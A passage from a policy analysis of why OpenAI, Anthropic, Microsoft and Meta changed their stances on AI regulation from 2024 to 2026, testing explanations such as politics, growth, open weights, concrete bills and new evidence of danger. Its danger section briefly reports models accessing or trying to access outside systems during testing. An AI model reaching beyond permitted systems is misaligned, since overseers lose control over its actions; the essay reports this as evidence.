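The retreat from licensing began before Donald Trump returned to office. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 came 11 weeks before the 2024 election. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said at the start of 2024 that companies were already regularly telling policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China.

The new administration may have made OpenAI's position more extreme. In 2024 the company had only opposed one state bill, but in 2025 it asked the White House for preemption of state frontier rules. The change of administration explains Microsoft's shift better. Microsoft was neutral on SB 1047 under Biden, and Smith criticised pre-approval before a Republican chairman in May 2025. But the company began lobbying for weaker European rules in 2023, while Biden was president.

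The politics of AI regulation changed again in 2026, under the same president. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, by September Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Klobuchar and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. Cruz had earlier compared SB 1047 to a DMV. OpenAI, which was lobbying Congress publicly and privately at the time, could now ask for mandatory rules without annoying the people in power.

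The administration had also started intervening in releases before settling how to do so. In July Lehane complained that officials were testing models before their framework was complete, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach". A company in that situation may prefer a law simply because it is easier to plan around. But these interventions can't have started OpenAI's turn, because the company endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May, before Trump's order on testing and before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models.

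#### Commercial growth and open models

A company with more customers loses more money when a regulator delays a product. OpenAI's business grew rapidly after 2023, which could explain why it became less willing to wait for permission. Anthropic also grew, and it asked for less regulation in 2024 and 2025 than it had in 2023.

But both companies kept growing in 2026, and then asked for more regulation. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted in September that both were preparing to go public. That could make a company more or less willing to support regulation, because investors dislike both delays and the risk that the government will suddenly take a product off the market.

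OpenAI changed its position quickly in Illinois. In April 2026 it still supported SB 3444, a liability shield that, according to PPC Land, covered catastrophes that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the two companies were on opposite sides of the state's liability debate. By the end of May, OpenAI had endorsed compulsory audits instead. One would expect a growing company to want protection from lawsuits, but OpenAI's commercial interests can't have changed that much in a few weeks.

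Open models better explain Meta's position, since licensing threatened its open releases more than OpenAI's closed models. Mistral, a French developer that also releases its weights, made a related complaint to Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open developers whose customers choose their own safety controls. But Google opposed SB 1047 as firmly as Meta did while keeping the weights of its Gemini models private, so open models can't explain all the opposition to regulation. They also don't explain OpenAI's changes.

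#### Concrete bills replacing abstract ones

A company can support a hypothetical law without having to comply with it, and can imagine that its scope will be narrow and the officials enforcing it sensible. Opposition should therefore grow when a real bill appears, and OpenAI's record on the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 fits this well.

The same explanation fits Microsoft's behaviour in Europe and Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047. It also explains when OpenAI retreated, which the change of administration can't. A sincere supporter of regulation might behave the same way, because an actual bill can contain mistakes. But OpenAI identified hardly any in its letter on SB 1047, which makes a general reluctance to accept binding rules more likely.

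Illinois's SB 315 is the main exception, because OpenAI endorsed it before passage even though it imposed heavier duties than California's law. The explanation could still hold if, as Lehane remarked, the large states were going to regulate anyway. A company may fight a bill while it can still hope to avoid any law, then try to influence the text once it can't. By May 2026, preemption had repeatedly failed in Congress, and two large states had enacted their own laws. This explains why OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, but not why it asked California in August for stricter rules when no one was proposing them.

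#### New evidence of danger

AI models became visibly more dangerous in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks for them, some for less than $50 a run. Later in the year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing, as Reuters reported.

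Forkast, a news site, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in in July had clearly accelerated OpenAI's move towards regulation. That move was already under way, as OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 in May and published its federal blueprint in June. Mythos could have influenced those earlier steps, and OpenAI mentioned in the blueprint early signs that AI was speeding up its own development. But OpenAI was still backing the liability shield the month Anthropic announced Mythos, so any effect can't have been immediate.

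The duties OpenAI asked for after July, monitoring during testing and notifying the victims of break-ins, were closely related to its own accident. It would have had less reason to choose them if it were only trying to please officials or burden competitors.

Danger also helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI changed position at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute notes that both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other in June. Each made this conditional on other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopping too. Meta's case is less clear. Reviewers noticed that it had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, but their evidence ended before the July break-in, and a trade group Meta belongs to had opposed SB 315 in May.

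However, OpenAI asked for regulation one level weaker in 2026 than it had in 2023, when the most capable model on sale was GPT-4. If danger were the whole explanation, the company should have asked for at least as much in 2026.
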